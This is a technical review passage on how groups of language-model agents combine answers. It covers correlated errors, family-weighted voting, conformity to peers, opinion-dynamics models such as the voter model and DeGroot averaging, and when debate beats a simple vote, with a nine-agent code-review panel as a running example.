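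Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model shared failure with a hidden score for each model on each question. The score is partly a difficulty common to all models and partly the model's own noise, and the model errs when the score is too low. If all models have accuracy α and their hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error of even an unlimited panel cannot fall below

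Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, the floor is about 23%.

Even predictions that account for pairwise correlations underestimate how often all the models fail together. When Chen fitted the same kind of statistical model to the pairwise correlations on the mathematics problems, it predicted that all 67 language models would fail on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the observed rate. Using each pair's own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. There was no shortfall in pools of two models, but it grew as the pool got larger. Some problems apparently cause almost every model to fail for a common reason, and averaging over pairs dilutes their effect.

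A low β does not guarantee a gain either, because the group still needs a way to identify the right answer. Chen tried several "routers", programs that send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. None clearly beat using the best model for every question. One router, itself a language model, sent every question to that model.

### One model, one family, several developers

The largest difference in error correlation is between repeating one model and mixing several. Chen compared repeated samples of the best model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.80, with six different models of similar accuracy, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42. Three votes from the repeated model are worth about 1.2 independent votes, while three from different models are worth about 1.6. The mixed trio was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. On mathematics problems, where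 different models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

Using models from several families instead of one makes less difference. The table includes results from *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images. The methods differ, so the figures are best compared within each row.

| Error correlation | Same family | Different families |
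|---|---|---|
| Chen, easier mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Bugaud, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Three of the most strongly correlated pairs of judges in Kohli's study were models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the original nine judges had been worth.

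Even a real fall in correlation may prevent few shared errors. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, they are both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each err on 20% of questions, lowering the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of questions both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the less correlated partner errs on 25% of questions, both are wrong on 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

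Gorbett and colleagues found this pattern among 15 models on five sets of claims. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With the first classifier, two models from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for two models from the same family. With the second, the figures were 8.9% and 8.4%, so mixing families appeared slightly harmful. But some families that appeared only in mixed pairs had less accurate models. Correcting for this removed the second difference and left the first at about one percentage point.

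### Reweighting votes and choosing members

Giving each model family one vote stops a large family from dominating. In Bugaud's study, five of the 17 models belonged to one family. On 2.5% of the questions in one benchmark, the best model was right but the majority was wrong. A vote weighted by accuracy got none of these questions right. When each family first settled on an answer and the families then voted, accuracy on these questions rose to 26%.

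The method also gave weak families more influence, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the easy questions that made up nearly half the benchmark. The gains and losses roughly cancelled. A version that favoured accurate families gained 0.5 points on this benchmark but lost 0.6 on another, where the largest family was particularly good at reading text in images. Because family voting only reweights the answers, it can't correct an error that most families share.

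Choosing a different mix of models can lower the correlation between their errors. Turkmen and colleagues show that if errors were independent, the best panel would contain the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, they propose building the panel one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers provide the most information about the truth beyond what the panel already provides. In one medical example, a panel of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% was wrong, while a mixed panel averaging 72% was right. This is only one example, but they also report that their method did better than choosing models by accuracy on all three datasets they tested. The method needs questions with known answers to estimate how the models' errors are related.

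Tieman and Markou choose the models for a group without using an answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, since texts with a common structure take less space when compressed together. They then removed the part of this effect that length and choice of characters would explain. On all ten benchmarks, models whose responses were less similar by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest.

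Five-model panels chosen for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of similar ability. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. Their members were no more accurate individually, so the improvement came from members disagreeing more when they were wrong. In about a third of the avoided errors, the panel reached no majority rather than the right answer. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain is small because existing models differ little from one another.

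### Different evidence

Some errors come from missing information, and choosing different models for the group cannot fix them. Two of the ten hardest Colombian questions concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include. All 15 models got one of these questions wrong, and only one model got the other right. Another question depended on a court ruling that was probably issued too late to be in the models' training data.

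Supplying the document would address this kind of failure, but if every agent receives the same document, it becomes a shared cue, and an outdated copy could mislead the whole panel. The software team could instead have one agent read the code without the programmer's description, another run the tests and a third search earlier bug reports, so that their errors would have different sources. The agents also need different tools, because if all nine run the same tests, a gap in those tests can mislead them all.

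None of these studies measured how much giving models different documents or tools reduces the correlation between their errors. The argument for doing so is based on the mathematics of shared cues and on the robots that overcame a misleading stripe by taking readings from the floor again.

### When wrong answers scatter

Shared difficulty does less harm when it leads models to different wrong answers, because the right answer can then win without a majority. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that this helps even when only three agents vote. If each agent is right 45% of the time and all errors fall on one wrong option, the vote is right 42.5% of the time. If the errors are split evenly between two wrong options and ties are broken at random, the vote is right 49.3% of the time. *From Discovery to Decision* proves that merging different wrong answers into one can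 never improve the result of a vote.

Mixed panels have a similar advantage on numerical estimates. Averaging several answers from one model doesn't remove that model's bias, but the biases of different models may partly cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a team of five small models from different families made better rough estimates than its members did. On mathematics, science and knowledge questions, mixed teams beat their average member but not their strongest one.

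Votes for correct answers can also be split. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) analyses tasks with several acceptable answers. If the software team asks for a repair instead of a verdict, 60% of the agents might propose working repairs, split evenly between two designs, while 40% propose the same faulty one. A vote among many agents would choose the faulty repair, with 40% of the vote against 30% for each working design. Running reliable tests on each proposal would find a working one.

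## How an agent changes its answer after hearing others

The result of a debate depends on what each agent would answer alone and on the update rule, which is how agents change their answers after hearing others. Swarm engineers program this rule into their robots, but language models have no programmed rule, so researchers have to measure how the models respond.

### Copying one neighbour or joining the majority

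Under the voter model, an agent copies the opinion of one randomly chosen neighbour. Under the majority rule, it considers its own opinion along with those of several neighbours and adopts the one held by the majority. *A Phase Transition for Opinion Dynamics with Competing Biases* (2025) traces the voter model to studies of spatial conflict in biology and the majority rule to the physics of magnets.

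Suppose six of the software team's nine agents say "unsafe", three say "safe", and one of those three now updates its answer. Six of its eight neighbours say "unsafe", so under the voter model it switches with probability 6/8, or 75%. Under the majority rule applied to the whole panel, it counts six against three and is certain to switch. If it applies the majority rule to itself and only two random neighbours, it switches when both neighbours say "unsafe", which has probability 6/8 × 5/7, or about 54%.

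If an agent from the larger camp updates instead, it switches to "safe" with probability 3/8 under the voter model and 3/8 × 2/7, or 11%, under the majority rule with two neighbours.

If the agent that updates is chosen at random from the nine, "unsafe" has a 25% chance of gaining a supporter under the voter model (3/9 × 6/8) and a 25% chance of losing one (6/9 × 3/8). These chances are equal at every split, so the expected number of supporters stays at six. The panel eventually becomes unanimous, and its chance of settling on "unsafe" is 6/9, the share that answer had at the start. Under the majority rule with two neighbours, the chance of a gain is 18% and the chance of a loss is 7%. The lead therefore tends to grow, and the panel settles on "unsafe" 89% of the time. Neither rule involves checking the code, so these figures are the same when the change is actually safe.

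The voter model and majority rule have different adoption curves, which give the probability P that an agent holds an answer after updating when a share x of its peers hold it. For the voter model, the curve is the straight line P = x. For the majority of three opinions, it is P = 3x² − 2x³, an S-shaped curve that lies below the line when x is less than one half and above it when x is more. Larger samples make the S steeper, approaching a jump at one half.

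### How strongly models follow a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured this curve for ten language models using a choice with no right answer. They gave one agent at a time a list of all the other agents and the opinion each supported, with each opinion labelled only by a letter such as k or z. The agent replied with the opinion it wanted to support. The prompt left out the agent's own current opinion, so the list was almost the only thing that could guide its choice.

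Nine of the ten models approximately followed the curve

P = ½(tanh(βm) + 1),

where m is the share of agents supporting an opinion minus the share opposing it, and tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, sets the steepness. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and at very high β it always joins the majority.

| Share of peers with the answer | Voter model | Majority of three | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
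|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 40% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 60% | 69% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 69% | 83% | 99% |

The critical value of β is 1, where the curve and the voter model's line have the same slope at an even split. Above 1, an opinion with a narrow lead gets more than its current share of the next choices, so the lead grows. Below 1, it gets less than its share, and the group moves back towards an even split.

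A growing majority can stop short of unanimity. In a large group with β = 1.5, the split settles at about 93% to 7%, because agents then leave the majority by chance as often as others join it. Chance fluctuations can quickly bring the group to unanimity only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents. That threshold is 1.1 for nine agents, 2.0 for fifty and 3.5 for a thousand.

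In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve, and it leaned slightly against the majority when the split was nearly even. For most models, β fell as the group grew. Unanimity became practically unreachable at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents.

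An inability to count long lists does not explain the fall. When De Marzo and colleagues asked for the most frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo followed majorities far more strongly. Two of five prompt wordings gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, and when the opinions were "yes" and "no", models were so biased toward "yes" that the S shape disappeared. Labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" might cause a similar problem.

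The effect of group size may also depend on the prompt. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 55% to 65% of GPT-4o-mini agents conformed at every group size tested, but the prompt told the dissenters to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

### How often peers overturn an answer

Unlike the agents choosing between letters, a software reviewer has grounds for its answer. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested how well models keep to such answers. They had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then asked again after telling them what other models had supposedly answered. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that the models changed to the peers' wrong one.

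| What the model hears | General knowledge, multiple choice | Graduate science, multiple choice | Factual recall, no options |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who sound certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

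A strict majority rule would give zero in the first row, because one peer against the agent's own answer is a tie. Some of the answers the model abandoned were probably guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers it had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. With four wrong peers, the model still abandoned 14.7% of these answers in general knowledge and 34.4% in graduate science.

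Models changed their answers to match their peers most often when they could not check them, as with a remembered date. On general knowledge questions, hearing four wrong peers made models abandon between 1.8% and 83.7% of their correct answers, depending on the model, and a model's size did not predict its rate.

Making models more stubborn may lead them to ignore correct peers as well as wrong ones. The strongest previously published remedy, a prompt called Reflection, helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on general knowledge but made them accept 15.3 points fewer valid corrections. Working through the question before answering improved both figures, but only in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer.

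Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) measured a lower average in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. When seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, the 12 open-weight models adopted it in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% when the models reasoned first. Without reasoning, models assigned to "Group Blue" in the prompt adopted a wrong majority's answer in 16.4% of trials when the majority was also from Group Blue, but in only 4.2% when it was from "Group Green". The voter model and the majority rule count opinions without regard to who holds them, so neither can produce this gap.

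Current commercial models conform too. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six of them, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4, to fill a blank in a sentence. They first found words that a model regularly chose on its own, then told it that other participants had all picked the one it chose less often. The model's use of that word rose by an average of 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 with ten, but changed little after five. At ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the participants chose a word that the model never used and that changed the sentence's meaning, the average increase was zero. Peers would therefore probably sway these models most on borderline software changes, where the models already find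 both verdicts plausible.

Two studies varied the number of disagreeing peers finely enough to plot how often a model adopts its peers' answer, and both found an S-shaped curve. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, gave a model its own earlier yes-or-no answer along with the share of its ten peers who disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash became more likely than not to switch when more than about 70% disagreed, and GPT-4o-mini when 40–50% did. The threshold also depended on the direction of the switch. For Gemini's answers about attitudes, it took 63% disagreement to turn a yes into a no and 93% to turn a no into a yes.

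The threshold could decide what happens to a divided panel. If nine agents split five to four, each agent in the minority disagrees with five of its eight peers, or 62.5%. With a sharp threshold of 70%, it keeps its answer and the panel remains split. If the split is six to three, each minority agent disagrees with 75% of its peers and switches. With a threshold of 45%, even the majority in a five-to-four split would be inclined to switch, because half of each majority agent's peers disagree with it.

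*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) found that the threshold also depends on how plausible the claim is. Mistral-7B needed about 2 endorsing peers out of 10 to accept a plausible temperature forecast, 5 for a borderline one and 10 for an implausible one. The S shape is weaker evidence here, because the prompt described the agent as someone who tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept.

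Overall, the agents' measured behavior is closer to a majority rule with a movable threshold than to the voter model. The threshold depends on the model, the question, the wording and the peers' identity, so it has to be measured for each panel.

### When agents report a confidence

An agent could also report a number, such as 70% confidence that a change is safe. In the DeGroot model, the standard theory for such opinions, each agent updates its number to a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' current numbers. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested three assumptions behind this model.

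- **Averaging:** an agent at 30% that hears 70% should end somewhere between the two.
- **A conserved mean:** when influence is balanced, the group's average should not change. If agents at 30% and 70% each move 10 points towards the other, their average is still 50%.
- **Indifference to wording:** how much one agent moves another should depend only on their connection, so the same number should have the same effect however the message puts it.

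The tests covered eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and 45 claims, of which fifteen were true, fifteen were popular myths, such as the three-second memory of goldfish, and fifteen were unsettled. For each exchange, Dhayalkar wrote a chat history in which the model had already stated a confidence between 5% and 95%, added a message giving a peer's confidence, and asked for an update. To avoid sampling noise, Dhayalkar measured the updated confidence as the average of all possible two-digit replies, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Seven starting confidences, seven peer confidences, four wordings and 45 claims make 8,820 exchanges per model. Each model also had 315 controls with no peer message, which brings the total for all eight models to 73,080.

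In the table, drift is the percentage-point change in two agents' average confidence after each has heard the other. The averaging theory predicts zero in every numerical column.

| Model | Updates outside the range of the two opinions | Updates away from the peer | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Large simulated groups mostly accept false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3% | 21.9% | +22.9 | +24.8 | Yes |
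| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 18.6% | +10.0 | +9.6 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3% | 8.1% | +0.3 | −7.0 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1% | 21.5% | +6.9 | −2.5 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 13.2% | +10.2 | −1.5 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 24.2% | +10.7 | −4.0 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 14.3% | +18.7 | −8.8 | No |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 4.7% | +5.0 | −8.4 | No |

Averaging failed in every model, but peers did not cause all of the failures. Models also changed their figures when the prompt only asked them to reconsider. Counting only the updates that went against this drift lowers the percentages in the first column to between 3.7% and 12.7% for seven of the models, and to 38.0% for the smallest. The second column, which covers exchanges with at least 30 points of disagreement, is not corrected for drift, so some of the moves away from a peer that it counts may be drift too.

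The pair's mean was not conserved either. A typical exchange moved it up or down by 7 to 25 points, depending on the model. This is not necessarily a fault, because a model that knows the answers should correct a starting figure that someone else chose. Llama did so, becoming more confident in true claims and less confident in myths. The two smallest Qwen models became more confident in both by about the same amount, so they were agreeing rather than drawing on knowledge.

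In simulations that differed only in the peers' wording, groups of Qwen2.5 3B ended with an average confidence of 30% when peers sounded certain and 61% when they sounded unsure.

### How small drifts add up in a group

Repeated exchanges can turn a small drift into a large error. Even without new evidence, a group whose mean confidence rises by two points per round would go from 30% to 90% in thirty rounds. To see whether this happens, Dhayalkar ran 640 groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds each. The agents were connected in a ring, a star, a small-world network or a complete network, and each updated after reading one neighbour's figure.

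Groups of Qwen2.5 7B finished with an average confidence in false claims of 73%, and groups of Gemma 3 4B with 79%. Groups of Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama rejected the false claims, finishing at 47%, 35% and 14%. Groups of Qwen2.5 3B also rejected them, but ended below 50% on the true claim as well. Depending on the model, the gap between a group's most and least confident members widened in 5.9% to 25.6% of rounds, which cannot happen if agents simply average their confidence levels.

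To study larger groups, Dhayalkar fitted a rule to each model's measured responses and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Groups of the two smallest Qwen models reliably became confident in the false claims. Groups of Qwen2.5 7B did so in 83% of the runs on those claims, and groups of Gemma 3 4B in 88%. Larger models were not always more resistant, since Qwen2.5 3B rejected the claims that the 7B version accepted.

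The last two results seem to conflict with the table, where both models drift slightly downwards on false claims, but the table averages over fifteen myths, four wordings and an even spread of starting figures. The groups discussed only two of the myths, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10% of their brains, and their opinions soon moved away from the starting mix.

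The network's shape had little effect on where groups ended up. In the simulations, how well connected the network was did not, by itself, explain any of the variation in the final mean. Among the groups of 12, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. This is weaker evidence against the classical theory than the paper's title suggests, because under balanced averaging the network determines how fast a group agrees, but the final mean equals the starting mean on any connected network. Stronger evidence against the theory is that starting opinions often mattered little. For three of the models, simulated groups that began at 30% ended in almost the same place as groups that began at 70%.

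Dhayalkar also added zealots, agents that keep announcing one opinion and never change it, fixed at 95% confidence in the claim. Making 10% of a group zealots moved its final mean confidence by at most 15 points. But the share of runs that reached agreement fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5 3B, from 91% to 70% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 100% to zero for Llama. The zealots did not win the group over or split it into two opposed camps.

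Part of that fall may come from how agreement was measured. A run counted as agreement if the standard deviation of opinions was below 12 points. If that includes the zealots' own opinions, a group with 10% zealots at 95% and everyone else at exactly 50% has a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so it would not count as agreement even though all the other agents hold the same opinion.

### Which robot rules survive

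Dhayalkar's measurements rule out simple averaging for these eight models, but larger ones may come closer to it. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss a fictional person for 20 rounds and scored how positive each message was. The scores for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, followed the DeGroot model almost perfectly, while those for Mistral Large fitted it poorly. The prompt asked agents to combine others' messages with their own views, which encourages averaging. He, Zhang and colleagues also estimated the weights from the same discussions they used to test the fit, which is an easier test than predicting new discussions.

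The robots on the black and white floor choose a colour rather than average, so most of the refutation does not apply to them. It does affect the voter model's prediction that an answer's chance of winning equals its starting share, because that prediction depends on a conserved mean. Suppose agents copy a randomly chosen neighbour, except that an agent holding "safe" ignores one in ten neighbours who say "unsafe". If three of nine agents start with "safe", its chance of winning rises from 33% to 44%. If 30 of 90 do, it rises to 96%. A preference too small to notice in a single exchange can therefore decide the outcome in a large group, as drift did in Dhayalkar's simulations. Swarm engineers use the same effect deliberately when they have robots advertise better options for longer, and they call copying under this scheme the weighted voter model.

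The majority rule does not assume that the group's mean stays constant, but both rules assume that a unanimous group stays unanimous. Language models can break this assumption, and the agent that produced a new total for the treasure chest did so. On De Marzo and colleagues' curve, an agent whose peers all agree still chooses the other option 12% of the time at β = 1 and about 0.2% of the time at β = 3.

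The finding about network shape may not extend to discrete choices either. Dhayalkar's agents heard one neighbour at a time, so several neighbours could not reinforce one another. When Banerjee and Moghaddas showed each agent how many of its neighbours held a claim, the claim reached 67% of the group on average in tightly clustered networks and 43% in nearly random ones. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 100 agents on ten networks, starting with 80% on one side. A "no" majority always won on every network, while a "yes" majority always won on a lattice but never on the complete network, where every agent sees all the others.

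Discrete rules can also describe real discussions if researchers first measure the rules' parameters. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from the majority rule and let each agent hold a private answer that could differ from the one it stated. In their model, an agent facing an opposing majority states the majority's answer with some probability, and otherwise states its own. The researchers estimated this and other probabilities from the logs of language model teams. As their model predicted, teams gained less from discussion when more agents hid their disagreement.

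Dhayalkar's results support measuring first. For all eight models, averaging's error in predicting the real agents' next step was 1.3 to 4 times as large as the fitted rule's. However, nobody has run 10,000 real agents to check the large simulations. The models were also small. Each agent held a single number about a single claim and, unlike agents in a standard debate, gave no reasons for it.

The S-shaped curves predict that when the nine reviewers start a debate split six to three, they will settle on the majority's answer more than two-thirds of the time, whether or not the majority is right. This prediction would fail if the agents checked the code instead of counting opinions, because they would then change sides mainly towards the correct answer. The team can check for drift before it runs any debates, using a test that Dhayalkar recommends for known false claims. The team would show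 a single agent past changes that proved unsafe, along with a peer's confidence that each is safe, and see whether the agent becomes more confident that they are safe.

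## When discussion improves on a vote

Suppose each of the nine software reviewers first judges a change alone, with a 70% chance of being right, and the panel then follows the voter model until everyone agrees. Copying keeps the expected number of reviewers with the right answer constant, so the panel settles on that answer with probability 6/9 if six reviewers start with it and 4/9 if only four do. Averaged over all possible starts, the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as one reviewer working alone.

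A vote taken before any copying is right 90.1% of the time. It is always right when six agents start with the right answer and always wrong when only four do, but starting with six is far more common. Copying makes the result uncertain in both cases. Out of 100 panels, it would correct about 4 that began with a wrong majority and lead about 24 that began with a right majority to the wrong answer.

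A discussion therefore improves on a vote only if members with the right answer persuade those who disagree more often than members with a wrong answer do, and by enough to make up for what is lost when members copy each other.

### Debate as a count of answers

Choi and colleagues proved that a simple model of debate also leaves the agents' expected accuracy unchanged, although debate could be better than copying because agents read one another's reasons. In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the counts. After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it has just seen, including its own.

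Suppose each reviewer starts with seven counts for the right verdict and three for the wrong one, so that its chance of being right is 70%. On average, 6.3 of the nine answers in the first round will be right. Adding the nine answers to a reviewer's counts gives an expected 13.3 right counts out of 19, which is again 70%. The chance rises to 15/19, or 79%, if eight answers happen to be right, and falls to 11/19, or 58%, if only four are. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value a martingale.

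The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees, including itself. This holds when identical agents all see one another's answers. It can fail when each agent sees only some of the others, as in a ring or a line. In a small test, however, Choi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed nearly constant in sparsely connected debates.

The counting model and the voter model share only conservation. In the voter model, agents discard their old opinions, and the group always ends up unanimous. In the counting model, agents keep their old counts, so each round moves beliefs less than the one before, and the agents may never agree.

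The theorem also concerns the average agent, not the vote at the end of the debate. In the example, a vote taken after one exchange is right 87.9% of the time, compared with 90.1% without the exchange, even though each agent is still right 70% of the time. After the exchange, every agent's belief depends on the same nine answers, so their errors become correlated.

The counting model assumes that a sound argument and a poor one have the same effect, so it can't be used to test whether the quality of an argument matters. Other assumptions give different results. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a proof that debate converges to the truth when it starts from a correct answer, and proposes replacing equal agents with a leader and supporters to avoid the martingale.

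### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues then compared voting and debate among five copies of a model. Their seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which all the agents read each other's answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
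|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote also took less computation, because each agent answered only once. The results were similar for three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, where debate and voting usually scored within about a point of each other.

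Qwen's two-round debate scored lower than its vote overall because of one benchmark, arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. Llama's debates scored lower than its votes on five of the seven benchmarks.

To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues tracked the agents' average accuracy from round to round and found it essentially flat. Qwen's agents stayed at 80% on medicine, but on formal logic they fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. On arithmetic, a lone Qwen agent scored 81%, while the agents in the first recorded round averaged 54%, so the record seems to begin after the first exchange. If so, reading one another's work substantially lowered the agents' accuracy on arithmetic, which the theorem does not predict.

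Technical problems may explain some of debate's poor results in experiments. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that debate transcripts can grow longer than a model is set up to read, with no error message. Correcting this turned debate's 1.8-point deficit against voting into a tie.

To measure how much a bias towards the truth could help, Choi and colleagues also ran debates in which an agent that had given the right answer could never change it. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 82.9%, well above the vote. Nobody can use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the answer. A practical substitute, in which agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, reached 75.8%, slightly below a plain vote.

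### How large an advantage the right answer needs

*Self-Organized Collective Decision Making* (Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, 2014) introduced the weighted voter model, in which agents give better options an advantage by advertising them for longer. In simulations with 100 agents and two equally good options, the chance of the swarm settling on an option equalled the share of agents that favoured it at the start, as in the ordinary voter model. When one option was better, the swarm was more likely to choose it at every starting share, and this effect was stronger in larger swarms. Adding noise to the agents' quality measurements did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

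Let q be the number of disagreements that the right answer wins for each one it loses. If i of N agents start with the right answer and copying continues until all agree, the panel ends up right with probability

(1 − q^(−i)) / (1 − q^(−N)).

The same formula gives the probability that a gambler who starts with i chips reaches N chips before running out, if the gambler wins on average q one-chip bets for each one lost. As q approaches 1, the formula reduces to i/N, the voter model's result.

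For the robots on the black and white floor, q is the ratio of the average advertising times for black and white. When the floor is 66% black, q is 6.6/3.4, or 1.94, and 20 robots that start evenly split should choose black 99.9% of the time. When the floor is 52% black, q is only 1.08, and they should choose black 69% of the time.

The software team's starting number i varies from one change to the next, so the table averages the formula over all possible values of i, weighting each by how often it occurs when nine independent agents are each right 70% of the time.

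| q | Disagreements the right answer wins | Panel right after copying to consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70.0% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 83.4% |
| 1.37 | 58% | 90.1% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 98.1% |

Discussion therefore beats the initial vote only if q exceeds about 1.37. At q = 1.2, the agents recognise the truth better than chance, and each ends up more accurate than it would be alone, but the panel would still do better by voting on its first answers. The break-even value falls as panels grow, from about 1.53 for three agents to 1.26 for twenty-five, because a small advantage adds up over more encounters.

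Discussion can help overall and still overturn some correct votes. At q = 1.5, a panel that starts with four right answers reaches a correct majority 82% of the time, while one that starts with five loses its correct majority 11% of the time. Discussion helps most when the initial vote is close or wrong.

These calculations assume that q is the same for every change. A misleading description could push q below 1 on the changes where most agents start out wrong, and discussion would then reinforce the error.

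### What could give right answers an advantage

Discussion improves on a vote most directly when agents can check each other's reasoning. Suppose one reviewer points out that a change releases a lock before the program has finished writing to a file. The others can read those lines and confirm the fault, and a mistaken objection should fail the same check. If a reviewer runs the program and reports a crash, the others can confirm that just as easily. The advantage depends on checking a fault being easier than finding it. It would be much smaller for a remembered date, which an agent either knows or doesn't.

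Agents could also give more weight to confident peers. Zhu and colleagues proved that if answers with higher stated confidence are more often right, and agents add counts in proportion to confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round instead of staying constant. Language models tend to sound confident whether or not they are right, so Zhu and colleagues first trained them to give high confidence scores to right answers and low ones to wrong answers. The training also rewarded a model for reaching the right answer after reading its peers' answers and scores.

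In the formula, a panel with no right answers at the start (i = 0) stays wrong whatever the value of q. Real debates can produce an answer that no agent started with, but it helps if an agent already has the right one. Zhu and colleagues also varied the starting answers, by sampling ten answers to each question and starting the debate from five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates with at least one right answer at the start from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

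With both changes, five Qwen agents scored 93.2% on school mathematics, compared with 90.8% for a vote and 84.7% for ordinary debate. On graduate-level science questions not used in training, Qwen scored 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for a vote, and Llama scored 35.2%, compared with 29.0% for a vote.

Some of the improvement over the vote could come from the training itself, which the voting agents did not receive. A better comparison is with models that Zhu and colleagues trained to combine answers without the confidence reward, starting from equally varied answers. The models trained with that reward did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama.

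Variety among the first answers alone only weakly predicts how much debating helps. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the two was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Variety also matters less when there are only two possible verdicts, because a panel already has both unless it is unanimous, and adding wrong answers for the sake of variety can eliminate a correct majority.

### Corrections and new errors

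A simple way to estimate q is to divide the number of wrong answers agents correct by the number of right answers they abandon. Ferreira and colleagues counted these changes in debates among small models, and corrections always outnumbered new errors. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

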